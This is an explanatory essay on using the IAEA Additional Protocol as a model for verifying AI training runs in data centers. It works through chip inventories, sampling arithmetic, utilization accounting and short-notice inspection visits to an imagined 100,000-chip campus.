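# The IAEA Additional Protocol as a model for inspecting AI data centers

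## What the Additional Protocol added, and what a data-center inspection would check

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. It supplements an older, narrower agreement by requiring the state to give the IAEA more information about its nuclear industry and to let inspectors into more places at shorter notice. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997, and each state negotiates its own version from it.

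Artificial intelligence has no such arrangement, but researchers and some official bodies have begun to ask how one government could check what another government, or a company on its territory, does inside the large data centers where AI models are made. The Protocol is a useful precedent because its drafters had to plan for a state that leaves something off its declaration.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

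The older agreement is the comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude one and place all of its nuclear material under it. The state reports what material it holds and where, and IAEA inspectors visit those places to check the reports against their own counts and measurements. These checks are called safeguards. Each year the agency draws a conclusion on whether the state has diverted any of the material to other uses.

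The weakness was that inspectors went to reported facilities, because their job was to verify reported material. Inside those facilities, they generally had routine access only to specific "strategic points", according to a 2002 IAEA booklet. Iraq had an agreement of this kind, but after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that the country had also built nuclear facilities it never reported. *Additional Protocol* (2024), a fact sheet from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, traces the Protocol to the IAEA's failure to notice them. Even a perfect count of the material at the declared sites would not have revealed the secret ones.

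North Korea's case, a year later, was different. According to the fact sheet, the state had diverted plutonium at a reactor it had declared and had hidden the diversion from inspectors who were present.

Safeguards specialists call a declaration *correct* if the listed material is where the state says it is, in the stated amount, and *complete* if nothing that belongs on the list is missing. An inspector can test correctness by going to the listed places with a scale and a detector. No fixed number of visits can establish completeness, because undeclared material could be anywhere else. The distinction mattered in South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in July 1991 as a state without any. In 1992 the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to report on both the correctness and the completeness of South Africa's first declarations, since a country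 with that history could have an accurate list and still have material that was not on it.

The IAEA responded with a reform plan called Programme 93+2. It could carry out part of the plan under its existing agreements with states, but the rest needed new legal authority, which the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 supplied. A state with a Protocol must declare its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may go anywhere on a nuclear site, and to other places where nuclear material is or may be present. They can also make short-notice visits, called complementary access, to check for undeclared activity or clear up a question about a declaration. Notice is usually 24 hours, but in some cases two hours. On these visits inspectors can examine records, use radiation detectors and take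 environmental samples of dust, soil, water or air, which a laboratory analyses for traces of nuclear work.

None of these rights can prove by itself that a state's declaration is complete, so the IAEA has had to decide how much inspection is enough. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains the current method. For each state, a team of analysts works out the paths by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, including paths through undeclared facilities. The team estimates how long each path would take, using a standard model of an undeclared plant, and groups the paths into those that take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. The agency puts the most inspection effort into short paths and paths through the most sensitive material. For the undeclared steps, it relies on fieldwork, mainly complementary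 access, and on analysis at headquarters of everything else it knows about the state.

The IAEA draws a "broader conclusion" for a state that passes this scrutiny, which covers the absence of undeclared material and activities as well as the fate of the declared material. It drew this conclusion for nine states for 2001. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, puts the number at 75, with the evaluation still under way for another 63 states that have both agreements in force. Fewer than twenty Protocols have entered into force since the start of 2016, going by the dates in the James Martin Center's list and the IAEA's later additions, so most of those 63 states are still being evaluated about a decade or more after their Protocols gave inspectors access.

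By the IAEA's count, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force as of 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol and 47 did not. Guinea and Somalia have since joined the 144, Somalia on 10 April 2026 according to the IAEA's legal records, which brings the total to 146 if nothing else has changed.

### What there is to count in a data center

An AI data center contains no uranium, and the things an inspector might count there need some introduction.

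An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100, a common type, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost around $30,000 in 2025. Operators wire thousands of such chips into a cluster to work together on one job. The job a chip or cluster is running is its workload. The two workloads that matter most here are training, which produces or changes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. The weights are stored as an ordinary file. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

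People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Public estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the computing resources used to train frontier models have doubled roughly every six months for the past decade, which amounts to about a millionfold increase.

A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The rationale is that powerful models have so far needed enormous amounts of computation, which takes buildings, chips and electricity that are hard to hide. But FLOP is only a proxy for a model's risks. Developers find more efficient methods, so a run below the threshold may produce a model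 that would once have needed a run above it. Some newer models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

An inspector who counts chips learns what a site could do but much less about what it did, because the same chips can train a model in March and serve customers in April. Enriched uranium can still be weighed later, but a completed computation leaves nothing behind on the chip, so the remaining evidence is the weights file and whatever records the operator kept. A data-center inspection would therefore mostly test claims about activity over time. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a newsletter post from a company that promotes such checks, gives a typical example, that certain computing capacity is "only being used for inference and not training".

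### The reference rule and an imagined site

Whether an inspection could succeed depends on the rule being checked. The worked examples in the following sections all use the rule that *any training run above a set amount of FLOP must be declared in advance and must take place at a declared site*, meaning one that the state or operator has reported to the inspectorate.

The rule comes, slightly adapted, from Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which neither may carry out a run above the threshold "unless it is declared and monitored". He does not specify a declared site, but monitoring presupposes that the inspectorate knows where the run is happening, so the addition is small. Under his scheme national law would oblige laboratories, cloud companies and the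 operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare those records with chip inventories and, when something looked wrong, ask for managed access, a visit arranged so that inspectors get their answer without seeing sensitive information. (Daley doubts that anyone can fully separate the answer from the secrets around it.)

The rule lets a state train a model of any size if it declares the run beforehand, so each side gets advance warning of the other's runs. Daley argues that this bargain makes sense only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A side that does expect this has a strong reason to hide its runs. Daley assumes that neither side does, and says he has not shown this to be true.

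An operator could break this rule in three ways. It could declare a run but understate its size. It could carry out an undeclared run at a site the inspectorate already visits, which resembles the case of North Korea's reactor. Or it could train the model at a data center that is on nobody's list, much as Iraq kept nuclear facilities off the list. An inspectorate that is good at catching understated runs may be unable to find an unlisted data center. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre makes a similar division in its chapter on verifying training compute, which has one section on declared amounts and another on verifying that there are no undeclared training runs.

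The examples assume that one operator runs 100,000 AI chips on a single campus, which its government has declared. The operator trains its own models there and sells inference to customers. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed and half that in practice. The assumed threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. These are round numbers, chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

The whole site then performs 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. If all its chips worked on one training run, the run would reach the threshold in about 23 days and could match the largest runs of 2025 in about 116. If the operator used only a tenth of the chips, a threshold-size run would take 231 days, while the other 90,000 chips kept serving customers. In a year the site performs about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for nearly sixteen threshold-size runs.

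The site's total FLOP exceeds the threshold many times over every year without any violation, because the rule concerns the size of a single run and most of the site's work may be inference. An inspector who confirms only that the chips are present and busy learns almost nothing about compliance. The inspector has to find out how the FLOP were divided among workloads and whether several apparently small jobs were parts of one large run.

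### Nuclear instruments and their candidate counterparts

No international inspectorate checks data centers against a rule like this one, and as of October 2026 no government has agreed to create one. Daley's secretariat is hypothetical. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), a law firm's summary from early August, lists a call by the head of Google DeepMind for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI and a report that the White House may consider an independent regulator for AI models. Both were ideas at that point, and neither includes foreign inspectors with a right of entry.

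The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that verifying rules on AI work in data centers "appears to be possible within a few years if serious efforts are made". The effort required would be large. One scheme requires purpose-built verification hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust to run computations without exposing private data.

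Finding undeclared sites requires other methods. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. It addresses a stricter rule than Daley's, but its methods would also apply here. Governments would locate and track nearly all existing AI chips at the outset, protect and reward whistleblowers, and allow challenge inspections, which are visits to places that one party suspects. MIRI estimates that a secret training network spread over many small sites would need tens of thousands of machines, with technicians visiting each one, any of whom might reveal it. This argument is much weaker for a single hidden building with a small, loyal staff.

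The United States and China, the two parties in Daley's case, are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards, and each has its own version of the Protocol. China's version gives inspectors no physical access to any facility, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and the American version excludes activities with direct national security significance. An AI agreement modelled on the full Protocol would require both governments to accept from the start terms that neither has accepted for its own nuclear industry.

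The table pairs each nuclear instrument with the AI measure closest to it in function. Everything in the right-hand column is a proposal.

| Nuclear instrument | What it is for | Candidate counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounts under the comprehensive safeguards agreement | Showing that declared material is all still there | Inventory of AI chips by location |
| Expanded declaration under the Additional Protocol | Giving a picture of the whole nuclear industry | Declaration of data centers, chip transfers and planned runs above the threshold |
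| Complementary access | Checking for undeclared activity at short notice | Short-notice visit to a data center, including halls the operator did not list |
| Environmental sampling | Finding physical traces of undeclared work | Measurements of power draw or electrical current that might give away a training run |
| Seals and examination of records | Detecting tampering between visits | Tamper-evident logs of chip use |
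| Managed access | Protecting secrets during a visit | Privacy-preserving computation in a data center that both sides have checked |
| Analysis of all information about a state | Finding sites that nobody declared | Chip tracking, whistleblowers and challenge inspections |

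## Declarations and inventories, from uranium accounts to chip counts

Before the Protocol, safeguards consisted mostly of bookkeeping, and an inspection still starts with the books. A nuclear plant's operator divides it into material balance areas and records what enters and leaves each one. At set intervals the staff count and measure everything on hand. The state sends the result to the IAEA as a physical inventory listing, an itemised report of the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material in the area. Inspectors arrive at about the same time to check it.

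The accounts then have to balance. The IAEA gives the sum in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the inventory at the beginning, X is what the area gained, Y is what it lost and PE is the inventory at the end. MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 1,000 kg, receives 500 kg, ships 450 kg and finds 1,046 kg at the end, its books show 1,050 kg, so the MUF is 4 kg.

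Whether 4 kg is a concern depends partly on the form of the material. Some plants handle only separate, identifiable items, such as numbered fuel assemblies. Their MUF should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other result. Other plants process uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas. Their books almost never balance exactly, because weighing and sampling have errors and some material stays behind in the equipment. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 1% at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

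The IAEA also judges the amount of material against the significant quantity, roughly the amount for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which a state would have to process further. Inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity between two inventories.

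At a large plant, the accounts alone cannot support that conclusion. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium between inventories. A measurement error of one percent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The operator could take enough for a bomb, truthfully report the loss as material unaccounted for (MUF), and stay well within the normal error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and the rules allow them to be present continuously at plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

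The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components, and inspectors return more often where that time is short. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

All of this depends on inspectors knowing the building. A state must send the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, and later a full description of the layout, the equipment and the expected flow of material. The IAEA uses this design information to draw the balance areas and choose the measuring points. It also lists the equipment the plant could not run without. Inspectors check that the finished building matches the description, and they can check again until the plant has closed for good.

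### What Article 2 adds

Article 2 of the model Protocol extends what a state must declare beyond nuclear material. Besides the mines, research, manufacturing and exports already mentioned, the main items in a 2021 U.S. Department of Energy summary are every building on a nuclear site, including those with no nuclear material, and the state's official plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The research a state must declare uses no nuclear material, so it would never appear in the material accounts.

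The state has 180 days after its Protocol enters into force to file its first declaration. It then files an update by 15 May each year and a report on exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter. If it has nothing to report under a heading, it has to write "nothing to declare". If an inspector later finds a centrifuge workshop, the state has therefore made a false statement and cannot claim that it was never asked.

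Export reports let the IAEA compare one state's paperwork with another's. It already does this for nuclear material under the older agreements, matching the shipments one state reports with the receipts another reports and sending out lists of those that do not match. It leaves out mismatches below about 0.002 of a significant quantity (16 grams for plutonium).

### A declaration for the imagined site

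A data center operator could file much the same documents. The table shows a possible declaration for the campus of 100,000 AI chips. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs 150 megawatts.

| Part of the declaration | Nuclear model | Entry for the imagined site |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan | Design information; Article 2's list of buildings | Every building on the campus, including empty halls |
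| Chip inventory | Physical inventory listing | 100,000 entries, each with serial number, chip model, hall, rack and slot |
| Arrivals and removals | Inventory changes | Each delivery, swap, resale and scrapping, with the name of the other party |
| Power capacity | List of essential equipment | Grid connection and generators, 150 megawatts in all |
| Network | List of essential equipment | Which chips share fast links, and the largest group that can work on one job |
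| Large runs | Declared enrichment level at a centrifuge plant | Planned FLOP, dates and assigned chips for each run above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Future plans | Ten-year plans | Halls under construction and chips on order |

The entries for power and network help an inspector test the chip list. A hall with 8,000 unlisted chips would need about 12 megawatts, so the inspector could ask why the site has cables and cooling for 162 megawatts when its listed chips need only 150. The gap alone would not prove that the site has hidden chips, because an honest operator may have built spare capacity.

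The network between chips indicates what kind of job they can do. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so a hall whose servers have only slow links between them is poorly suited to such training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention a stronger version of this idea, in which some chips are physically confined to fixed sets that are impractical for training.

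A count of chips alone would also mislead, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The IAEA handles the same problem with uranium by using a unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg of uranium counts as 0.25 effective kilograms at 5% enrichment and as 81 at 90%. A chip list would need a similar weighting by speed, and the parties would have to agree on how to measure it. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so two honest operators could declare figures for the same hall that differ by a factor of two.

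The entry for large runs has the weakest nuclear precedent. The operator of a centrifuge plant declares its enrichment level, and inspectors can sample the uranium to check whether the plant has exceeded it. Inspectors cannot measure a run's FLOP total from a physical sample, so they would have to work from the operator's records. The section on checking a declared run covers this process.

### Krawec's study of 24 IAEA tools

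In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) asked which IAEA verification tools AI governance could borrow. She listed 24 tools that IAEA analysts use to evaluate a state and sorted them by the source of their information: the state itself, the agency's own fieldwork, or other sources such as news reports and tips from other governments. She then looked for an equivalent of each tool in model development and in computing hardware. For each one, she asked how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need several governments, who would want to do it, and whether anyone could do it within about a year. She took no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

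Of the three tools Krawec examines in detail, she gives the highest rating to the one that depends least on governments, the IAEA's internal database of open sources. Software searches the web with nuclear keywords and collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. It adds new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding each item. Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one from public material without anyone's permission. It could include shipping data on AI hardware.

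Krawec gives her medium rating to voluntary reporting. Some states send the IAEA more than the rules require, such as extra trade data or monthly instead of yearly reports. AI developers do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests that they could add summaries of the computing they used, incident reports, and results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. Developers might agree to this to head off legislation, she argues, but they could stop at any time.

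Krawec gives the low rating to the hardware inventory, her equivalent of the physical inventory listing. Developers or data-center operators would report their chips, processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems to a central authority, which would keep the lists confidential, as the IAEA does. She considers the idea sound but rates it low because no existing authority could compel anyone to file such a list.

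These are one analyst's judgements, and each rating combines four questions into a single grade, so "low" does not mean that chips are hard to list. Her rating also depends on the assumption that an international body has to come first. In nuclear safeguards, the state collects figures from its operators, keeps its own accounts, and reports to the IAEA. A government could order its data centers next year to file chip lists under national law, and two governments could later agree to exchange their lists, though there would be no one to check them.

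The tool with the high rating would do little for the reference rule. Krawec concedes that its coverage would be incomplete, and public sources seldom give serial numbers or the size of a company's unannounced runs. It would be useful for checking the operator's list, since an inspector could ask about a new hall that appears in a press release but not on the list. Krawec recommends checking each source of information against the others, as the IAEA does.

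### How many chips an inspector has to check

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. They are separate items with serial numbers, they do not stick to the inside of pipes, and counting them does not involve the kind of measurement error that leaves 80 kg of plutonium in doubt. If the list has 100,000 entries, there should be 100,000 chips on the floor, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero.

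High-end chips are also better suited to tracking than the other inputs to an AI model. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity and water are bulky, but both have many other uses. High-end chips are specialised, and using them at large scale generally requires big data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also focuses on locating and tracking chips, because AI development depends on them.

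An inspector does not have to look at all 100,000. The IAEA has a formula for the number of random checks, n:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items on the list, D is the smallest number of missing items that would matter, and β is the highest chance the inspectorate will accept of overlooking all of them. If an inspector picks n items out of N, each missing item has a 1 − n/N chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all D stay out is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

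If 1% of the chips on the site's list, or 1,000 chips, are missing, an inspector who checks 300 random entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1%, or 100 chips, are missing, that chance falls to about 26%, and it takes about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. At two minutes each, those checks take 100 hours, or about three working days for four inspectors.

Whether they need to depends on what the missing chips could do. At an average of 40% of full speed, 100 chips would take about 79 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years, and about 8,000 chips would take one year. For this rule, then, 8,000 chips is the closest equivalent to a significant quantity, and 38 random checks would have a 95% chance of revealing the loss of that many. A thief who wanted to finish the run in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips, and ten checks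 would be enough to expose that loss.

An operator might spread the theft over many sites. A state with twenty campuses like this one could collect 8,000 chips by removing 400 from each. The formula then calls for 749 checks across the twenty sites, which is still about 38 at each. Sampling can still detect a theft spread this thinly, as long as one inspectorate sees all the results.

Honest mistakes are a bigger nuisance, because the list goes out of date as technicians replace failed chips. If the operator replaces 3% of its chips each year, it makes about eight swaps a day, and a week-old list has about 57 wrong entries. An inspector who checked 300 entries against that list would find at least one wrong entry about 16% of the time, even with no violation. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm rate at around 1% when it tests nuclear accounts. With 38 checks the rate would be about 2%,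 which is another reason not to take a larger sample than the rule requires. A more current list would also reduce false alarms. At some fuel plants, operators file their data in an electronic mailbox in near real time, so that inspectors who arrive at short notice on a random date have current figures.

An operator who diverts material can also disguise the loss. The IAEA warns of operators who replace missing fuel with dummies or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Data center operators could use both methods. A dead or slower chip can carry the right label, and software that reads serial numbers runs on the operator's own machines. If an inspector recognises a fake only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of detecting a 1% substitution, compared with 95% if the inspector always recognises fakes. Baker and colleagues also warn that the manufacturer might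 be colluding with the operator, especially if both are in the same country. They suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips, or taking some apart and scanning them.

Borrowing chips from another site to pass an inspection is easier to deal with, since the IAEA already counters the same tactic with nuclear material by inspecting several plants at the same time. Chips fit on a truck, but removing 8,000 of them from one hall and installing them in another takes time.

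Sampling from the list is also limited to detecting listed chips that are missing from the floor. To find unlisted chips on the floor, the inspector has to choose racks at random from the site plan and check whether the chips in them are on the list. Neither method can find chips in a building that appears on no plan.

### Why a full count leaves the computing unaccounted for

If inspectors find all 100,000 declared chips in place, they have confirmed the inventory but not how the operator used the chips. A nuclear material balance compares the stock at the start and end of a period. For computation, inspectors can compare only the amount the site could have performed with the amount the operator reports. The nearest nuclear case is a reactor, where the amount of plutonium formed in the fuel is calculated from the operator's record of the heat produced. Unlike computation, though, a reactor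 leaves spent fuel that can eventually be measured.

The chips at the imagined site would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they ran at full speed all year. The earlier estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁷ assumed that every chip worked around the clock at half speed. If chips also stand idle for a fifth of the time, because of faults, maintenance and gaps between jobs, average utilization falls to 40% and the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run at the 10²⁶ threshold would then be about 8% of the site's annual total.

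Inspectors would have to detect that 8% despite large uncertainty in the total. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming, and there is no simple way to deduce it even from physical measurements. On the imagined site, just over three percentage points of average utilization amounts to 10²⁶ FLOP, so an operator that ran its chips at 44% and reported 40% could hide an undeclared run.

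Under the IAEA's statistical approach, for a missing run of this size to stand out by three standard deviations, inspectors' estimate of the site's yearly total would need a standard deviation of about 2.6%. Nuclear plants achieve 0.2% to 1%, but they measure a physical material, not computation. More frequent reports would help detect a fast run, since 10²⁶ FLOP performed within a single quarter is nearly a third of that quarter's total. They would help much less with a run that used a tenth of the chips for most of a year.

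Baker and colleagues describe a way around part of the problem, which is to count hours and leave the FLOP to the declarations. An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show how many hours its chips were active, and chip-hours are already the unit in which the industry bills its customers. The inspector then works out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

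A declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 50% utilization accounts for about 56 million of the site's 876 million chip-hours in a year. Utilization is again the weak point, this time the figure for the declared run. An operator whose run reached 50% could claim that it was inefficient and reached only 25%, which would raise the declared use to 111 million chip-hours. The difference is enough to hide a second run of the same size, and the declared hours would still match the metered total.

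Inspectors can guard against understated utilization by assuming a high figure whatever the operator says, and leaving the operator to explain any gap between the computation this implies and the amount declared. Honest operators with inefficient software would then be unable to explain the gap satisfactorily. Baker and colleagues propose assuming the utilization that good engineers achieve in practice, about 50% for training, and helping weaker operators reach it, with compensation if necessary. They still expect significant error. Their scheme also requires the parties to agree on what counts as an operation, because training software often computes the same intermediate result twice to save memory, and counting the repeats can raise the total substantially.

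Declared runs are easier to check than the inference for customers that takes up most of the site's hours. If the operator declares one threshold-size training run in a year, the inspector still has to decide whether the other 90-odd percent of the chip-hours were really inference. Baker and colleagues note that for a rule that concerns only training, inspectors need to establish how much of the computing went into training and how much into everything else, but not what the inference produced. They suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' jobs for this purpose, with some way of verifying the classification, or that the confined sets of chips described earlier could handle the inference.

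The count would be much more valuable if two governments agreed to limit how many AI chips each may own, weighted by speed. An inspector would then need an accurate inventory and some assurance that no large clusters exist elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspector could ignore utilization, because the rule would not depend on what the chips were doing. However, a cap on chips would restrict the sale of inference as much as training, while the reference rule lets the operator serve as many customers as it can.

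## Short-notice access to a declared site

The operator supplies the chip list, the job records and the figures for declared runs, so an inspectorate would also want to see the site for itself. The Additional Protocol calls such visits complementary access. Article 4 sets the conditions for them, Article 5 lists the places inspectors may visit and Article 6 names the activities they may carry out. Thirteen members of the European Union signed a version that follows the model article by article, and the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998) gives its text.

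### The grounds for a visit

The agency may visit any place on a nuclear site, or any mine, ore store or location with certain waste, to check that the state has nothing undeclared there. It needs no grounds for suspicion. To visit a declared laboratory that uses no nuclear material, or a factory that makes centrifuge parts, it needs a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, conclude from the negotiating record that this question may come from any information the agency has. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the United States Congress, note that inspectors may also enter military facilities for safeguards purposes under both the Protocol and the older agreement.

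Article 4 also forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may not visit every laboratory on a state's list one by one. They must choose "on a selective basis", according to the model text quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, training material from PNNL, an American government laboratory. In the European version, the parties also agreed to keep the frequency and intensity of the Protocol's activities to the minimum its purpose requires.

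An AI agreement that sent inspectors to every declared data center once a month would be hard to reconcile with that restriction. In nuclear safeguards, regular visits are routine inspections under the older agreement, and complementary access supplements them. An AI agreement that copied only the Protocol's visits would leave out those routine inspections.

Article 6 gives inspectors different powers in different places.

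| Place | When the agency may go | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Selectively, with no prior question | Look, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Mines, ore stocks, exempted material, some waste | Selectively, with no prior question | Look, count and measure the material, use radiation detectors, take environmental samples, examine records of its quantity, origin and fate |
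| Closed-down facilities | As far as necessary to confirm the closure | Look, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Declared research without nuclear material; equipment factories | To settle a question or inconsistency | Look, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records |

The row for nuclear sites does not include examining records. This matters little at a nuclear plant, because the older agreement already lets inspectors read the plant's material accounts during ordinary inspections. A data center has no such accounts, and its records are the best evidence of what the chips have been doing. If an AI agreement copied the rule for nuclear sites, inspectors on a short-notice visit could walk the halls and seal a cabinet but could not ask to see a log. The rule for equipment factories, which does cover records,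 would be a better model.

The drafters would also have to decide who approves new inspection techniques. In 1996 Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain wanted each one to require the consent of the state concerned. Germany proposed approval by the IAEA's Board of Governors, so that the same methods would apply everywhere, and the United States wanted neither condition. The German proposal largely prevailed. For declared places, the agency has to show that a technique is feasible, consult the state and put it to the Board, which approves it if nobody objects. The question is more pressing for AI, because nearly all the techniques an inspector would want are new, and a state could refuse any of them under the rule that Algeria and the others preferred.

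### Notice, reasons and the chance to explain

The agency must give written notice of a visit, stating its reasons and planned activities. The notice period is usually 24 hours, but it drops to two when inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or a design check and ask to see another place there. In exceptional circumstances it can be even shorter.

If the agency has a question about a declaration, it must let the state answer before requesting access, unless it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. According to the IAEA (2025), the agency put questions to Iran under this provision in 2019 and visited three undeclared places there in 2019 and 2020.

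Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay or obstruct them.

The notice periods were a compromise. The IAEA's own drafts required no notice when inspectors were already on the site. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed 24 hours for every visit. Algeria later asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria for 48. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, much of the difficulty was practical, because buildings without nuclear material might be locked and the officials escorting the inspectors might not have access themselves. The IAEA's staff argued that an inspector who wanted to look behind a door in a control room should not have to wait a day, but accepted that some notice was reasonable for a neighbouring building that nobody opened daily. In field trials, two hours' notice at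 most had been enough.

Unlike the Protocol, the older agreement lets the IAEA carry out some of its routine inspections without notice. An AI agreement that allowed surprise visits would therefore have a nuclear precedent.

### A visit to the imagined site

Suppose an AI agreement copies the Protocol's procedure and adds access to records. A thermal satellite image shows heat from a hall that the operator of the 100,000 chips has listed as empty. The government says the operator was testing the cooling. The inspectorate is not satisfied, and at 9 a.m. on Monday it announces that four inspectors will arrive at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

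The operator will probably hear of a request for access within hours. For nuclear visits in the United States, federal law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the government to send the operator written notice as soon as possible after the IAEA's request.

When the inspectors arrive, they ask for the site plan and the chip list. They should bring a copy of the chip list the operator filed before Monday, because otherwise the operator could correct its list overnight without them noticing.

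During the walk-through, inspectors visit every hall, including the supposedly empty one, and check for racks, power cables and working cooling. If that hall contains undeclared servers, they have found a clear violation of the duty to declare. They learn less in the other halls, because racks are loud and hot whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' queries.

For the chip check, one inspector looks up 38 random entries from the list, the number the sampling formula calls for, which takes a little over an hour. Meanwhile, another inspector checks randomly chosen racks against the list.

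The inspectors follow the cables to the network switches and compare the largest group of connected machines with the declared one. They might find fast links between a hall reserved for customers and the hall used for training. The operator can connect or disconnect halls through software, so the inspectors would have to treat every plugged-in cable as usable.

**Job schedules.** Operators of large clusters use scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs and records who ran each job, on how many chips and when. An undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days needs about 77,000 of the site's chips at half speed, so it would dominate an accurate schedule. But an operator hiding the run can delete the entry or divide it among a hundred accounts. Inspectors therefore need records that others hold, such as the power company's meter readings or the bills that customers received.

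A night-shift technician could tell inspectors whether the halls were unusually busy last month, and a salesperson could tell them whether the company turned customers away. Article 6 does not mention interviews. State officials may also accompany the inspectors, so staff would have to answer in front of them. An AI agreement would need to provide for private interviews.

By the end of the visit, the inspectors would know the hardware fairly well. How much they knew about the computing jobs would depend on the schedules, the outside figures and how willing employees were to talk.

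### How often a visit would coincide with a run

An inspector has the best chance of catching an undeclared run while it is under way. If the visits fall on random days, the chance that at least one falls during the run is:

P = 1 − (1 − L/365)ⁿ

If a run lasts L days and inspectors visit n times in a year, one visit misses the run with probability 1 − L/365, and all n visits miss it with probability (1 − L/365)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the imagined site, with the chips working at half speed.

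| Length of the run | Chips in use | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 24 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 100,000 | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 30 days | 77,000 | 29% | 64% | 87% |
| 60 days | 39,000 | 51% | 88% | 99% |
| 231 days | 10,000 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

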